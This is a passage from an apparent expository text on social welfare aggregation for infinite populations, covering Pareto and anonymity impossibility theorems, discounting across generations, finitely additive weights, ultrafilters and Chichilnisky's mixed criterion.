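Finite anonymity requires the compromise to treat individuals alike, in the sense that swapping the positions of finitely many individuals does not change the ranking. Neither the Pareto conditions nor expected utility requires this. Unlike the Pareto conditions, finite anonymity makes sense only if we can compare utilities between individuals.

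Suppose that every list of numbers between 0 and 1 is the profile of some option, and that the compromise has an expected utility and obeys Pareto weak preference. Let eᵢ again be the list with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere. Swapping individuals 1 and i turns e₁ into eᵢ, so by finite anonymity all individuals have the same weight c. Pareto weak preference makes c nonnegative. A gain of one unit for everyone is at least as good as a gain of one unit for the first n individuals, so

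L(1, 1, 1, …) ≥ L(e₁ + … + eₙ) = nc

for every n. The left side is a fixed real number, so c = 0. The compromise is then indifferent to a benefit for any finite number of people, which violates strong Pareto.

Unequal weights do not help if the inequality is limited. If no individual's weight is more than a thousand times another's and one weight c is positive, then every other weight is at least c/1000, and the first n weights add up to at least nc/1000. This sum grows without bound as n increases, so all the weights must again be 0. If everyone has a positive weight, the weights must therefore come arbitrarily close to 0.

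Without Pareto weak preference, equal positive weights are possible. If we consider only lists that are constant from some point on, we can score each list by subtracting its final value from every entry and adding the results. This score is linear and finitely anonymous, and it gives every individual weight 1. But (0, 1, 1, 1, …) scores −1 and (0, 0, 0, …) scores 0, so the compromise ranks the all-zero list higher, although nobody prefers it.

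For an uncountable population, strong Pareto fails even if we do not require equal treatment. Suppose again that every list with entries between 0 and 1 is a profile, and choose the compromise's scale so that a gain of one unit for everyone is worth 1. At most n individuals can have a weight of 1/n or more, since otherwise their weights would add up to more than 1. Every positive weight is at least 1/n for some n, so the individuals with positive weight form a countable union of finite sets, which is countable. Everyone else in an uncountable population has weight 0, and a benefit to one of them alone does not increase the compromise's value.

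This argument works only if some options affect only one individual. No such option exists if the individuals are the points of the interval from 0 to 1 and utilities vary continuously between them, because when one individual gains, so does everyone close enough to that individual. The ordinary integral over the interval then satisfies strong Pareto, although every individual has weight 0.

### Infinite rearrangements

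Finite anonymity covers only rearrangements that move finitely many individuals. A stronger condition requires indifference between any profile and every rearrangement of it. Goodman and Lederman (2024) note in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* that this condition contradicts strong Pareto, and credit the result to Van Liedekerke (1995).

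We can number the individuals in any countably infinite population by the integers …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. Let x give utility 1 to individuals 0, 1, 2, … and 0 to everyone else, and let y give utility 1 to individuals 1, 2, 3, … and 0 to everyone else. Shifting each individual's utility one place to the right turns x into y, so the compromise must be indifferent between them. But individual 0 is better off under x and everyone else is equally well off, so by strong Pareto x is better. This argument uses no lotteries and compares only two options, so the contradiction arises even if the ranking leaves other pairs of options unranked.

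Goodman and Lederman propose a weaker condition, Permutation Invariance, which requires that if x ranks at least as high as y, it still does after we rearrange both in the same way. In the example, this condition allows us to rank x above y, as long as we also rank every rearrangement of x above the matching rearrangement of y. Strong Pareto is compatible with this condition. For example, a ranking satisfies both if it places one option above another exactly when someone gains and nobody loses, and ranks two options as equal only when their profiles are identical. It leaves most pairs unranked.

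Goodman and Lederman also give a proof, which they credit to Askell (2018), that no complete ranking satisfies both strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance. Suppose the individuals are numbered 1, 2, 3, …, and let w give utility 1 to the even-numbered individuals, v to the odd-numbered ones and w⁻ to the even-numbered ones except individual 2. All other utilities are 0. Exchanging 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on turns w into v and v into w. If w were better than v, Permutation Invariance would make v better than w, and vice versa, so a complete ranking must rank them equal. By strong Pareto, w is better than w⁻, so v is also better than w⁻. But exchanging 1 with 4, 3 with 6, 5 with 8, and so on, while leaving individual 2 in place, turns v into w⁻ and w⁻ into v. Permutation Invariance then makes w⁻ better than v, which is a contradiction.

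Even without strong Pareto, no finitely additive weights with a positive total satisfy Permutation Invariance on all options that give utility 1 to one group and 0 to everyone else. This includes extensions of natural density. Suppose some weights did, and divide the individuals into three infinite groups by the remainder when their number is divided by 3. Exchanging two groups exchanges the options that give utility 1 to exactly one of them, so all three groups have the same weight m. The first two groups together are also infinite, so we can match their members one to one with those of the third. Exchanging them gives 2m = m, so m = 0 and the total weight is 0.

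Some rules that are not weighted sums treat all rearrangements of a profile alike. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) discusses one, the infimum rule, which scores a profile by the greatest lower bound of its entries. It gives a complete ranking but violates strong Pareto, because a gain for someone already above that bound does not change the score.

### Impossibility results without linearity

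According to the survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, the impossibility results for infinite populations come mainly from the conflict between Pareto conditions and anonymity. That conflict arises even without assuming linearity or using lotteries. The failures with options O, P, Q and O, A, B, C come from requiring nonnegative weights to reproduce the compromise, and they do not involve anonymity.

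The earliest such theorem appears in Peter Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965). The paper studies rankings of infinite sequences of utilities, with one entry for each period of time, and examines which assumptions about these rankings imply impatience, meaning a preference for earlier periods. Diamond attributed the theorem to Yaari. As Lauwers states it, no complete ranking of the sequences with entries between 0 and 1 satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity. Continuity here concerns changes in utilities, not mixtures of lotteries. It requires that if a sequence of profiles approaches x, so that the largest difference from x in any individual's utility tends to 0, and none of these profiles ranks above y, then x does not rank above y.

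A short proof uses a population with one special individual and, for every n, a block of n others. The members of block n have utilities 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. The special individual has utility 1 in profile x and 0 in profile y, and everyone else has the same utility in both. For any n, we can rearrange the utilities in y by giving the last block member's 1 to the special individual, moving every other utility in the block up by one member, and giving the special individual's 0 to the first member. For n = 4, the special individual goes from 0 to 1, and the block goes from (1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1) to (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4).

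Only n + 1 individuals have changed places, so by finite anonymity the new profile is as good as y. It differs from x only in that each member of block n has 1/n less. As n grows, these profiles approach x, so by continuity x does not rank above y. But strong Pareto requires x to rank above y. The proof does not need completeness. It works because, under continuity, a loss of 1/n per person becomes negligible as n grows, even though n individuals bear it and the total loss is always 1.

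Suppose a compromise has an expected utility and obeys Pareto weak preference on bounded profiles. If nobody's utility changes by more than ε, the compromise's utility changes by at most ε times the amount it gains when everyone gains one unit. The compromise is therefore continuous in the sense Diamond's theorem requires, so the theorem also explains why a linear compromise cannot combine finite anonymity with strong Pareto.

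Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra removed the continuity assumption in 2003. Basu and Mitra showed, as Goodman and Lederman report, that no real-valued function on profiles satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity if the set of utility levels is rich enough. The following proof uses only two levels, 0 and 1.

Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of the rational numbers between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the profile in which individual n has utility 1 if qₙ < r and 0 otherwise. Let x⁺(r) be the profile that also gives utility 1 to the lowest-numbered individual who has 0 in x(r). Suppose a real-valued function W satisfies both conditions. By strong Pareto, W(x(r)) < W(x⁺(r)).

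Now take a number s > r. Infinitely many rational numbers lie between r and s, so x(s) gives utility 1 to infinitely many individuals who have 0 in x(r). If the additional individual in x⁺(r) is not one of them, we can swap that individual's utility with that of one who is, and by finite anonymity W does not change. After any such swap, everyone who has utility 1 also has it in x(s), and x(s) gives utility 1 to infinitely many others. By strong Pareto, W(x⁺(r)) < W(x(s)).

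So the intervals from W(x(r)) to W(x⁺(r)) do not overlap for different values of r. Each contains a rational number, which would give uncountably many rational numbers. But the rationals are countable, so W cannot exist.

If the population is uncountable, strong Pareto rules out a real-valued W even without anonymity. By the axiom of choice, we can order the individuals so that every nonempty set of them has a first member. For each individual j, let x(j) be the profile that gives utility 1 to everyone before j and 0 to everyone else. If k comes after j, strong Pareto makes x(k) better than x(j). A real-valued W would therefore increase at uncountably many steps, and the intervals between successive values would again contain uncountably many different rational numbers, which is impossible because the rationals are countable.

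Weakening strong Pareto does not necessarily remove the conflict. Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, replace strong Pareto with a weaker Pareto condition that, roughly, does not require social value to rise when only finitely many utilities rise. They prove that no real-valued function satisfies both this condition and Diamond's equal treatment condition.

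Finitely additive weights have a similar limitation. If every individual has weight 0, some infinite sets also have weight 0. Each real number from 0.1 to 1 can be written as an infinite decimal, which defines a set of individuals. For example, 0.3141… defines the set of individuals numbered 3, 31, 314, 3141 and so on. Two different decimals share only finitely many initial strings of digits, so their sets overlap in finitely many individuals, who have total weight 0. If the whole population has weight 1, at most n of these sets can have weight 1/n or more, so only countably many can have positive weight. Since there are uncountably many sets, some have weight 0. A compromise with such weights is therefore indifferent to some changes that benefit infinitely many individuals by one unit each and harm nobody.

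These theorems rule out real-valued functions and continuous rankings, but they allow some complete rankings. According to Goodman and Lederman, Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete rankings satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity, although nobody can describe one explicitly.

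## First position: countably additive weights that differ between individuals

Anyone willing to give up finite anonymity can have a complete ranking that fits on one line. Number the individuals 1, 2, 3, …, scale each individual's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and choose positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … with total 1. The compromise scores each option by

u₀(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + w₃u₃(x) + …

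The sum is finite for every option and does not depend on the order of its terms. A gain for one person alone raises the score, so strong Pareto holds. The rule does not need the axiom of choice, and we can calculate with it. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the utilities of the first ten individuals determine the score to within 1/1024.

With such weights, the value of a benefit also grows gradually as it spreads to more people. If the first n individuals gain one unit each, the change is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ under the halving weights, which approaches 1, the value of one unit for everyone. Under natural density, the change is worth 0 for every finite n but 1 when everyone gains.

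The weights have to be unequal because equal weights must all be zero when any list of numbers between 0 and 1 can be a profile. A defender of countably additive weights can argue that a usable score in which everyone counts matters more than equal treatment.

### Infinitely many generations

*Utilitarianism and social discounting with countably many generations* (Feng, Ke and McMillan, 2022) extends Harsanyi's theorem to an infinite sequence of generations and obtains weights of this kind. McMillan's doctoral dissertation, *A Note on Dynamic Processes* (2022), gives two proofs.

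Each generation has finitely many individuals, who live for one period and share a public good, which may be a lottery. They also care about the goods that later generations will receive. An individual who lives in period t ranks sequences of goods by

U = u(cₜ) + d₁u(cₜ₊₁) + d₂u(cₜ₊₂) + …,

where cₜ is the good in period t, u is the individual's valuation of it, and the discount factors d₁, d₂, … have a finite sum. (The valuation u may also change from period to period.) In each period a planner ranks the sequences by a function of the same form, with valuations and discount factors of the planner's own.

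There are two further assumptions. First, in each period, everyone including the planner values the worst good at 0 and some other good at 1. The dissertation's example of a worst good is the extinction of that generation. Second, for any one sequence of goods, the utilities of all individuals in all generations have a common upper bound.

Under these assumptions, the planner satisfies Pareto weak preference towards all present and future individuals exactly when the planner's utility is a weighted sum of theirs, with nonnegative weights that have a finite total.

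The first proof starts from finitely additive weights, which exist because there is a common improvement. Any such weights are the sum of a countably additive part and a purely finitely additive part, and McMillan shows that the second part contributes nothing. Take any sequence and replace every good after period n with the worst one. Only finitely many individuals now have positive utility, so the purely finitely additive part contributes 0. The countably additive part contributes no more than before, since nobody's utility has risen. Restoring the later goods therefore raises the planner's score by at least what the purely finitely additive part contributed to the original score. But the planner discounts later periods, so this rise tends to 0 as n grows, and the contribution must be 0.

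This proof depends on the assumption that the planner discounts. A planner who scored sequences by the limit of the generations' utilities, wherever that limit exists, would also respect unanimity, but would not have a discounted utility function. The theorem therefore shows what weights are used by a planner who already discounts and respects unanimity, but gives no reason to discount. McMillan leaves open whether an ordinary weighted sum would follow without these assumptions about the form of the utility functions.

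### Why the weights are unique, and how they shrink

The weights are unique if, within each generation, nobody's valuation of that generation's own good is a weighted sum of the others' valuations, with negative weights allowed. Nobody in a later generation cares about the good in period 1, so when only that good varies, the period-1 planner's valuation must be a weighted sum of the first generation's valuations, and only one set of weights gives that sum. When only the good in period 2 varies, we already know the first generation's contribution, and subtracting it leaves the second generation's weights. The same step works for each later period.

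Suppose each generation is a single individual, everyone values goods the same way, and each individual discounts by a factor of 0.8 per period while the planner discounts by 0.9. The weights on successive generations are 1, 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. For the good in period 3, the first generation contributes 0.8² = 0.64, the second 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the third 0.09. The total is 0.81, which equals the planner's 0.9².

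In general, if individuals discount by d and the planner by δ, generation s has weight δˢ⁻²(δ − d) for s ≥ 2. The total weight is (1 − d)/(1 − δ), which is 2 in this example, so the first generation holds half of it. If the planner discounts by 0.99 instead, the total is 20 and the first generation holds 5 per cent.

If the planner also discounts by 0.8, every later generation has weight 0, because the first generation's utility function already matches the planner's. A planner who discounts by 0.7 would need to give the second generation a weight of −0.1, which conflicts with unanimity. For example, suppose a policy lowers u by 0.75 in period 1 and raises it by 1 in period 2. The first generation gains 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05, the second gains 1, and no later generation is affected, but the planner's score changes by 0.7 − 0.75 = −0.05.

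Feng and Ke (2018) had already found the general condition in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*. With a long enough horizon, and apart from exceptional cases, a discounting planner can respect unanimity without ignoring anyone if and only if the planner is more patient than the most patient individual.

Feng and colleagues find that, for distant generations, each weight is about δ times the one before, so a planner who discounts more heavily distributes weight less equally. In the formula above, the ratio is exactly δ from the second generation onwards.

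McMillan states the result for discount factors that may also differ between generations, but then the ratio between successive weights need not converge. For example, if the generations' discount factors alternate between 0.5 and 0.8 and the planner's is 0.9, the weights are roughly 1, 0.4, 0.24, 0.228, 0.146, 0.146, 0.099 and so on. The ratio eventually alternates between about 1.09 and 0.74. Over every two generations, the weight is still multiplied by a factor that tends to 0.81, or 0.9².

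### How much weight the first individuals hold

The table gives the share of the total weight that the first 10, 100 and 1,000 individuals hold under three rules.

| Number of individuals | Weights halve at each step | Weights proportional to 1/i² | Each weight 1% below the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 99.9% | 94.2% | 9.6% |
| First 100 | over 99.99% | 99.4% | 63.4% |
| First 1,000 | over 99.99% | 99.94% | over 99.99% |

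Weights that decline more slowly still give almost all of the total to finitely many individuals, though to more of them. For any countably additive weights on individuals 1, 2, 3, … with total 1, the sums w₁, w₁ + w₂, … increase towards 1. So for any ε > 0, there is some n for which the first n individuals have more than 1 − ε of the total weight, and the infinitely many others together have less than ε.

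This affects how the compromise ranks options. Under the halving weights, suppose each of the first ten individuals gains 0.001 units and everyone else loses one unit. The weighted gains are 0.001 × 1023/1024, or about 0.00100, and the weighted losses are 1/1024, or about 0.00098, so the compromise ranks the change as an improvement. Under the rule with 1 per cent steps, a gain of 0.0001 units for each of the first thousand individuals outweighs a loss of one unit for everyone after them.

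### Unbounded utilities

Weights with a finite total guarantee a finite score only when utilities have a common bound. Under the halving weights, for example, gains of 2, 4, 8 and so on have an infinite weighted sum. For this reason, McMillan calls the bound on the generations' utilities almost necessary.

If some individuals gain and others lose, the total can depend on the order in which we add their contributions. Suppose the weighted contributions are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in this order, they come to about 0.69. If we instead add two gains, then one loss, then the next two gains, and so on, the same contributions come to about 1.04.

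If each individual's utilities are bounded, scaling them to run from 0 to 1 prevents both problems. But it also determines how utilities compare between people, because the difference in utility between the best and worst options is then the same for everyone.

### Whether position is a reason to count less

Under the halving weights, a harm to individual 11 counts for 1/1024 as much as the same harm to individual 1, even if the two have identical interests and differ only in their place on the list. McCarthy and colleagues trace the dispute over impatience, which gives later generations less weight, to Frank Ramsey, who opposed it in 1928, and to Koopmans (1960) and Diamond (1965), whose approaches require it.

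Even small discount rates have large effects over long periods. At 1 per cent a year, a harm 500 years away counts for about 0.7 per cent of the same harm today. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) raises this objection against any positive discount rate, and lists radioactive waste and climate change among the problems affected.

In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen defends caring more about people nearer to us in time. John Broome observed that many philosophers find this practice reprehensible. Mogensen's argument rests on partiality between generations, the idea that an agent may have moral reasons to favour some people because of their relation to that agent.

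Partiality could justify the weights that one generation uses for its own decisions, but it is harder to justify a compromise for the whole group this way. Generation 1 has reason to favour itself over generation 50, generation 50 has reason to do the opposite, and a single set of weights cannot reflect both reasons.

### Uncertainty about who will exist

Another defence of discounting counts everyone who exists equally and discounts later generations only because they might not exist. Suppose generation i exists with probability 0.99ⁱ⁻¹ and nonexistence has utility 0. Generation i's expected utility is then 0.99ⁱ⁻¹ times its utility if it exists. The factors 1, 0.99, 0.9801 and so on add up to 100, which is the expected number of generations.

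Equal weights can be positive here because the proof that they must be zero needs an option that raises everyone's expected utility by one unit, and no such option exists. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, no option can raise generation i's expected utility by more than 0.99ⁱ⁻¹, so the weighted sum is finite even when every weight is 1.

The size of the discount then depends on the evidence about survival. Weights that halve with each generation would require an even chance of extinction at every step. The probabilities must also shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If generation i exists with probability 1/i, the sequence of generations is certain to end, but the expected number of generations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite. If there is a positive chance that the generations never end, the probabilities don't even tend to zero. This defence also doesn't apply to infinitely many individuals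 who are certain to exist.

Some policies change the chance of survival. Raising that chance from 0.99 to 0.995 per generation doubles the expected number of generations from 100 to 200. A planner who keeps the old discount factor would miss this benefit, so the probabilities have to vary with the policy.

### Weights on types

Another reply is to attach the weights to types of individual. A type is a complete description of the preferences an individual might have. As McCarthy and colleagues note, a planner who lacks information about people's values may model each person as an infinite set of types, even in a finite society. Zhou attributed this idea to Harsanyi's work of 1967–68.

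Suppose a planner acts for one person, who is of type k with probability 1/2ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, …. Option A is worth 1/k to type k, and option B is worth 0.6 to every type. Option A has an expected value of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/24 + …, or about 0.69, so the planner chooses it, although every type except type 1 prefers B.

These are the halving weights again, but now they are probabilities. Type 11 counts for little because the person is unlikely to have those preferences, and renumbering the types would not change its weight. Finitely many types still have almost all the weight, but this is unfair to no one because the person has only one type. Pareto weak preference is also easy to accept. If the person would like x at least as much as y whatever their type, the planner should rank x at least as high as y. The planner still has to put the types' utilities on a common scale.

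The device extends to a finite group. The planner computes each member's expected utility over the possible types and adds the results with equal weights. The planner then treats members the same if it has the same information about them.

With infinitely many actual individuals, weights on types are enough only if every option treats all individuals of the same type alike. Suppose there are two types, each with infinitely many members and a weight of 1/2. If every member of type 1 gains one unit, the compromise gains 1/2. If only one member gains, the type's weight doesn't determine how much the compromise gains. Dividing the weight equally gives each member a weight of 0, which violates strong Pareto, and dividing it unequally favours some members over others of the same type. We also can't set the types' weights by counting members, because both types have infinitely many and their shares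 depend on the order in which we count.

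## Second position: finitely additive weights that treat individuals alike

If any list of numbers between 0 and 1 can be a profile, treating individuals equally requires giving each of them weight zero. Under the second position, individuals have zero weight and an option's score is the population's average utility. In a finite group with equal weights, that average is the compromise score. In an infinite group, we can number the individuals 1, 2, 3, …, take the average over the first n, and let n grow. The limit, if it exists, is the long-run average, or Cesàro average. For an option that gives utility 1 to the members of a set and 0 to everyone else, this limit is the set's natural density.

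The case for this rule is strong. If finitely many individuals swap positions, the average over the first n stays the same once n is large enough to include them all, so finite anonymity holds. If everyone gains at least ε, every such average rises by at least ε, so the uniform gain condition holds too. The score is real-valued and linear, so the compromise can rank lotteries by expected utility. The rule also gives no extra weight to individuals early in the list. Under the halving weights, a gain of 0.001 units for each of the first ten individuals outweighed a loss of one unit for everyone else, but the long-run average falls by 1 in the same case.

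Discounting leads to the same rule as the discount shrinks to zero. Let individual i have weight (1 − δ)δⁱ⁻¹, so that the weights total 1. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, shows that as δ approaches 1, the weighted sum approaches the long-run average whenever that average exists. If the even-numbered individuals have utility 1 and the others 0, the average is 1/2 and the weighted sum is δ/(1 + δ), which is about 0.474 for δ = 0.9 and 0.497 for δ = 0.99. Each individual's weight tends to 0 as δ approaches 1.

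### Axioms for the long-run average

Harsanyi's theorem derives a linear score from preferences over lotteries, but the long-run average can also be derived without lotteries. According to Nakamura, Marcus Pivato (2022) and Li and Wakker (2024) characterised it for sequences of objects, and their key axiom is separability. This axiom says that if some individuals are equally well off in two options, how well off they are does not affect the ranking of those options. In 2023 Pivato used separability again for an infinite population scattered over time and space.

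Nakamura works directly with lists of utilities and proves that, among complete rankings of the bounded lists that have a long-run average, only the ranking by that average satisfies five axioms. Three of them are the uniform gain condition, finite anonymity and continuity under small changes in utilities. A fourth, one-generation additivity, requires that adding the same amount to one individual's utility in both options leaves the ranking of the two options unchanged.

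The fifth axiom, mean consistency, relates the ranking of two infinite lists, x and y, to their first n entries. For each n, we alter both lists by keeping each one's first n entries and replacing every later entry with the average of those n. If the altered x ranks at least as high as the altered y for all sufficiently large n, then x must rank at least as high as y.

The proof first shows that transferring utility between two individuals leaves an option equally good. Suppose individuals 1 and 2 have utilities 5 and 1 in one option, 3 and 3 in another, and everyone else has the same utility in both. Adding 2 to individual 2's utility in both options gives 5 and 3 in the first, and 3 and 5 in the second. These differ only by a swap, so the options are equally good. Finitely many transfers then turn each altered list into a constant list at the average of its first n entries. By the uniform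 gain condition, the higher constant list is better. Mean consistency extends this comparison to the original lists, and continuity settles the ties.

### Scores for lists without a long-run average

Some bounded lists have no long-run average. One example assigns 1 to individuals 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31 and so on (the earlier set without a natural density) and 0 to everyone else. Its averages over the first n individuals keep moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) regard the exclusion of such lists as a shortcoming of the earlier characterisations.

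We could score every list by the lower limit of its running averages, which is 1/3 here. Nakamura shows that some explicit scores of this kind satisfy the same five axioms on all bounded lists, but these scores are not linear. Swapping the 0s and 1s gives a second option that also scores 1/3. A coin toss between the two gives everyone an expected utility of 1/2, so it scores 1/2. The compromise would therefore prefer the coin toss to both options, which violates the independence axiom.

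Nakamura obtains a linear score by replacing one-generation additivity with full additivity, which requires that adding the same list to both options never changes their ranking. The rankings of all bounded lists that satisfy the axioms are then exactly those given by a linear score W that lies, for each list, between the lower and upper limits of the running averages.

Such scores exist by the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result on extending linear functions. Let U(v) be the upper limit of the running averages of v, and note that U(v + w) ≤ U(v) + U(w). We start with W equal to the long-run average on the lists that have one, where W = U. To add a new list v, we need a number W(v) with

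W(y) − U(y − v) ≤ W(v) ≤ U(z + v) − W(z)

for all lists y and z that already have a value. There is such a number because

W(y) + W(z) = W(y + z) ≤ U(y + z) ≤ U(y − v) + U(z + v).

Scaling y and z shows that W ≤ U still holds on every combination of v with the earlier lists. Adding the remaining lists one at a time, as in the extension from a common improvement, again uses the axiom of choice. Applying W ≤ U to −v shows that W(v) is at least the lower limit.

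The bounds matter because the earlier extension only kept L nonnegative. In the example, each block of 1s is longer than everything before it, so a list that is at least 1 throughout these blocks and has a long-run average must have an average of at least 1. Similarly, a list that is nowhere above the example has an average of at most 0 if it has one. Nonnegativity alone would therefore allow the set any weight from 0 to 1. The running averages narrow this to 1/3 to 2/3, but the choice within that range, like the numbering of the individuals, remains open.

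### Ultrafilters and invisible dictators

Another construction uses an ultrafilter, a collection of sets of individuals that we call large. The whole population is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and the intersection of two large sets is large. For every set of individuals, exactly one of the set and its complement is large. For weights that treat individuals alike, we also need every large set to be infinite.

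We can build one by starting with the sets that leave out only finitely many individuals. We then go through all the other sets in turn and add either the set or its complement, choosing one that shares infinitely many members with every intersection of finitely many sets already chosen. At least one always qualifies. If a set S shared only finitely many members with one such intersection A, and its complement shared only finitely many with another such intersection B, then A and B would share only finitely many members, which the earlier choices rule out. The construction also needs a form of the axiom of choice.

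Each large set gets weight 1 and every other set gets weight 0. These weights are finitely additive. Two disjoint sets cannot both be large. If neither is large, both complements are large, and so is the intersection of the complements, which is the complement of the union. The union therefore has weight 0, as additivity requires. To score an option with utilities between 0 and 1, we split the interval in half. For one of the halves, the individuals whose utilities lie in it form a large set. We split that half again and continue. The halves shrink to a single number, which is the option's score.

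This score satisfies finite anonymity and the uniform gain condition, but it is not an average. Either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered individuals form a large set. If the odd-numbered ones do, a gain of one unit for each of them outweighs a loss of a thousand units for each even-numbered individual. If we divide the population into a thousand groups by the last three digits of each individual's number, exactly one group is large. When everyone in that group gains one unit, the compromise ranks the change as an improvement, whatever happens to the other 99.9 per cent.

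Ultrafilters play a similar part in voting theory. Arrow's impossibility theorem is about rules that turn individuals' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If the group is finite, the rule respects unanimous strict preferences, and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, then one individual is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. Kirman and Sondermann (1972) showed that the decisive groups under such a rule, meaning those whose shared strict preferences always prevail, form an ultrafilter. In a finite population, this ultrafilter consists of all the sets that contain one particular person. In an infinite population there may be no such person, but some decisive groups make up as small a share of the population as we like. Kirman and Sondermann called this an invisible dictator.

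Finite anonymity is therefore too weak to capture impartiality. Nakamura reports that in the 1990s Lauwers required indifference to a wider class of rearrangements, those in which the ratio between an individual's new and old positions tends to 1. One such rearrangement swaps 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. It exchanges the odd-numbered and even-numbered individuals, so each group must have weight 1/2. This rules out ultrafilter weights, as does mean consistency.

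An ultrafilter can still give a genuine average if we apply it to the running averages of each list of utilities instead of to the utilities. The result is linear, lies between the lower and upper limits of the running averages, and gives the even-numbered individuals weight 1/2.

### Splitting the weights, and limit individuals

Kōsaku Yosida and Edwin Hewitt proved in 1952 that any nonnegative, finitely additive weights with a finite total split in exactly one way into a countably additive part and a purely finitely additive part. The proof takes only a few lines for a countable population where every set has a weight. Let m(S) be the weight of a set S, and let c(S) be the sum of the weights of the individuals in S. Any finite number of these individuals together weigh no more than S, so c(S) is at most m(S). The remainder m(S) − c(S) is then nonnegative and finitely additive, and it is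 0 for every individual.

For example, consider an equal mixture of the halving weights and an extension of natural density. The even-numbered individuals together have weight 1/3 under the first and 1/2 under the second, so they have 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 under the mixture. The odd-numbered individuals have the remaining 7/12. Under finite anonymity, every individual has weight 0, so the countably additive part disappears.

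We can think of the purely finitely additive part as weight on ideal individuals at infinity, which we call limit individuals. Each ultrafilter whose large sets are all infinite defines one, whose utility for an option is the score the ultrafilter gives it. If we add all the limit individuals to the population, every set of finitely additive weights on the original population corresponds to countably additive weights on the enlarged one. On a countable population, purely finitely additive weights fall entirely on the limit individuals. In the earlier example with policies a, b and c, the individual at the point 0 of the interval had this role.

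Ultrafilter weights put all the weight on one limit individual, the invisible dictator. Extensions of natural density give no limit individual positive weight. For any k, we can divide the population into k groups of weight 1/k by each number's remainder modulo k. Exactly one of these groups is large for any given limit individual, so that individual's weight is at most 1/k for every k.

### What the weights leave out

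In the earlier example, moving from O to Q gives individual i a gain of 1/i. Everyone is better off, but the compromise is indifferent between O and Q. The total gain of the first n individuals grows without bound as n increases, but their average gain falls, from about 0.0075 for the first thousand to 0.000014 for the first million. The compromise also ranks a gain of one millionth of a unit for everyone above a gain of 1,000,000/i units for each individual i, although the second is better for every individual before the trillionth.

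When each individual i gains 1/i, the limit individuals gain nothing, so the compromise would satisfy Pareto weak preference, and even a rule that counted only the limit individuals would not rank this as an improvement. But limit individuals are not actual people. If they have no moral standing of their own, their indifference is no reason to ignore a gain to every actual person.

The compromise also gives no weight to harm to any finite group. Nakamura's proof shows how this follows from treating individuals alike. Suppose individual 1 loses 100 units and everyone else gains one. If 201 of the others each give half a unit to individual 1, who receives 100.5 units in total, everyone ends up gaining at least half a unit. Such transfers don't affect the ranking, so the original change is an improvement. The same argument works for a loss of any size, any finite number of losers, and any fixed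 positive gain ε for everyone else. As ε shrinks to 0, continuity implies that the loss alone is no worse than the status quo. By Pareto weak preference it is also no better, so the compromise is indifferent between the two.

The compromise ranks two options equal if they differ for only finitely many individuals. So if the effects of two policies end after 10,000 generations, it ranks them equal, even if one of them makes all those generations miserable. A defender can reply that any finite group is a negligible share of an infinite population, just as one person is a tiny share of a billion. But one person's share of a billion is still positive, so an average over a billion people, unlike the infinite average, distinguishes between two options that differ for only one of them.

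Small probabilities make this worse. A one-in-a-trillion chance of giving everyone one unit of utility raises the score by one trillionth, which outweighs guaranteed harm to any finite number of people. Some infinite groups also get zero weight, such as the individuals numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, who make up only a thousand of the first million.

### Adding a discounted sum

Graciela Chichilnisky (1996) proposed a compromise between the first two positions in her work on sustainable development. She ruled out dictatorship of the present, under which changes to the utilities of sufficiently distant generations can never reverse a strict preference, and dictatorship of the future, under which changes to any finite number of generations can never do so. Ordinary weighted sums violate the first condition when utilities are bounded, and purely finitely additive weights violate the second.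 Among continuous, linear rankings in which a gain for any one generation counts as an improvement, those that remain have scores of the form

θ(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …) + (1 − θ)M(u),

where θ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the weights wᵢ are positive and total 1, and M is a score with purely finitely additive weights. By the Yosida–Hewitt split, any finitely additive weights on a countable population that are positive for every individual either have this form or are countably additive.

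The mixture satisfies strong Pareto because if individual i gains and nobody loses, the first term rises and the second cannot fall. With θ = 1/2 and the halving weights, the gains of 1/i now add about 0.35 to the score. The mixture also rejects the change that gave the first ten individuals 0.001 units each and took one unit from everyone else, since that change lowers the score by about 0.5.

However, the individual weights θw₁, θw₂ and so on cannot all be equal, so the mixture violates finite anonymity. For changes that affect finitely many people, it treats individuals as unequally as the first position does.

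The two terms can also pull in different directions, so that no option is best. Suppose each generation has utility 0.5 until one generation makes an investment. That generation has utility 0, and every later one has 0.6. With θ = 1/2 and the halving weights, investing in generation n scores

0.55 − 0.2/2ⁿ.

Waiting one more generation always raises the score, but never investing scores only 0.5, which is worse than investing in generation 3 or later. The pure average is the same whenever the investment is made.

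### Pooling infinitely many probability judgements

Finitely additive weights also appear when a group combines beliefs instead of utilities. Herzberg (2014), in *Aggregating infinitely many probability measures*, looks for a rule that turns any combination of the members' probabilities for events into probabilities for the group. The members may also stand for the many probability assignments compatible with one person's evidence.

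The rule must give an event probability 0 if every member does, and the group's probability for an event must depend only on that event and the probabilities that the members give it. Herzberg proves that if there are at least three possible states of the world, a rule meets these two conditions exactly when it uses the same function f for every event to turn the members' probabilities into the group's. McConway showed in 1981 that for a finite group, f is a weighted average.

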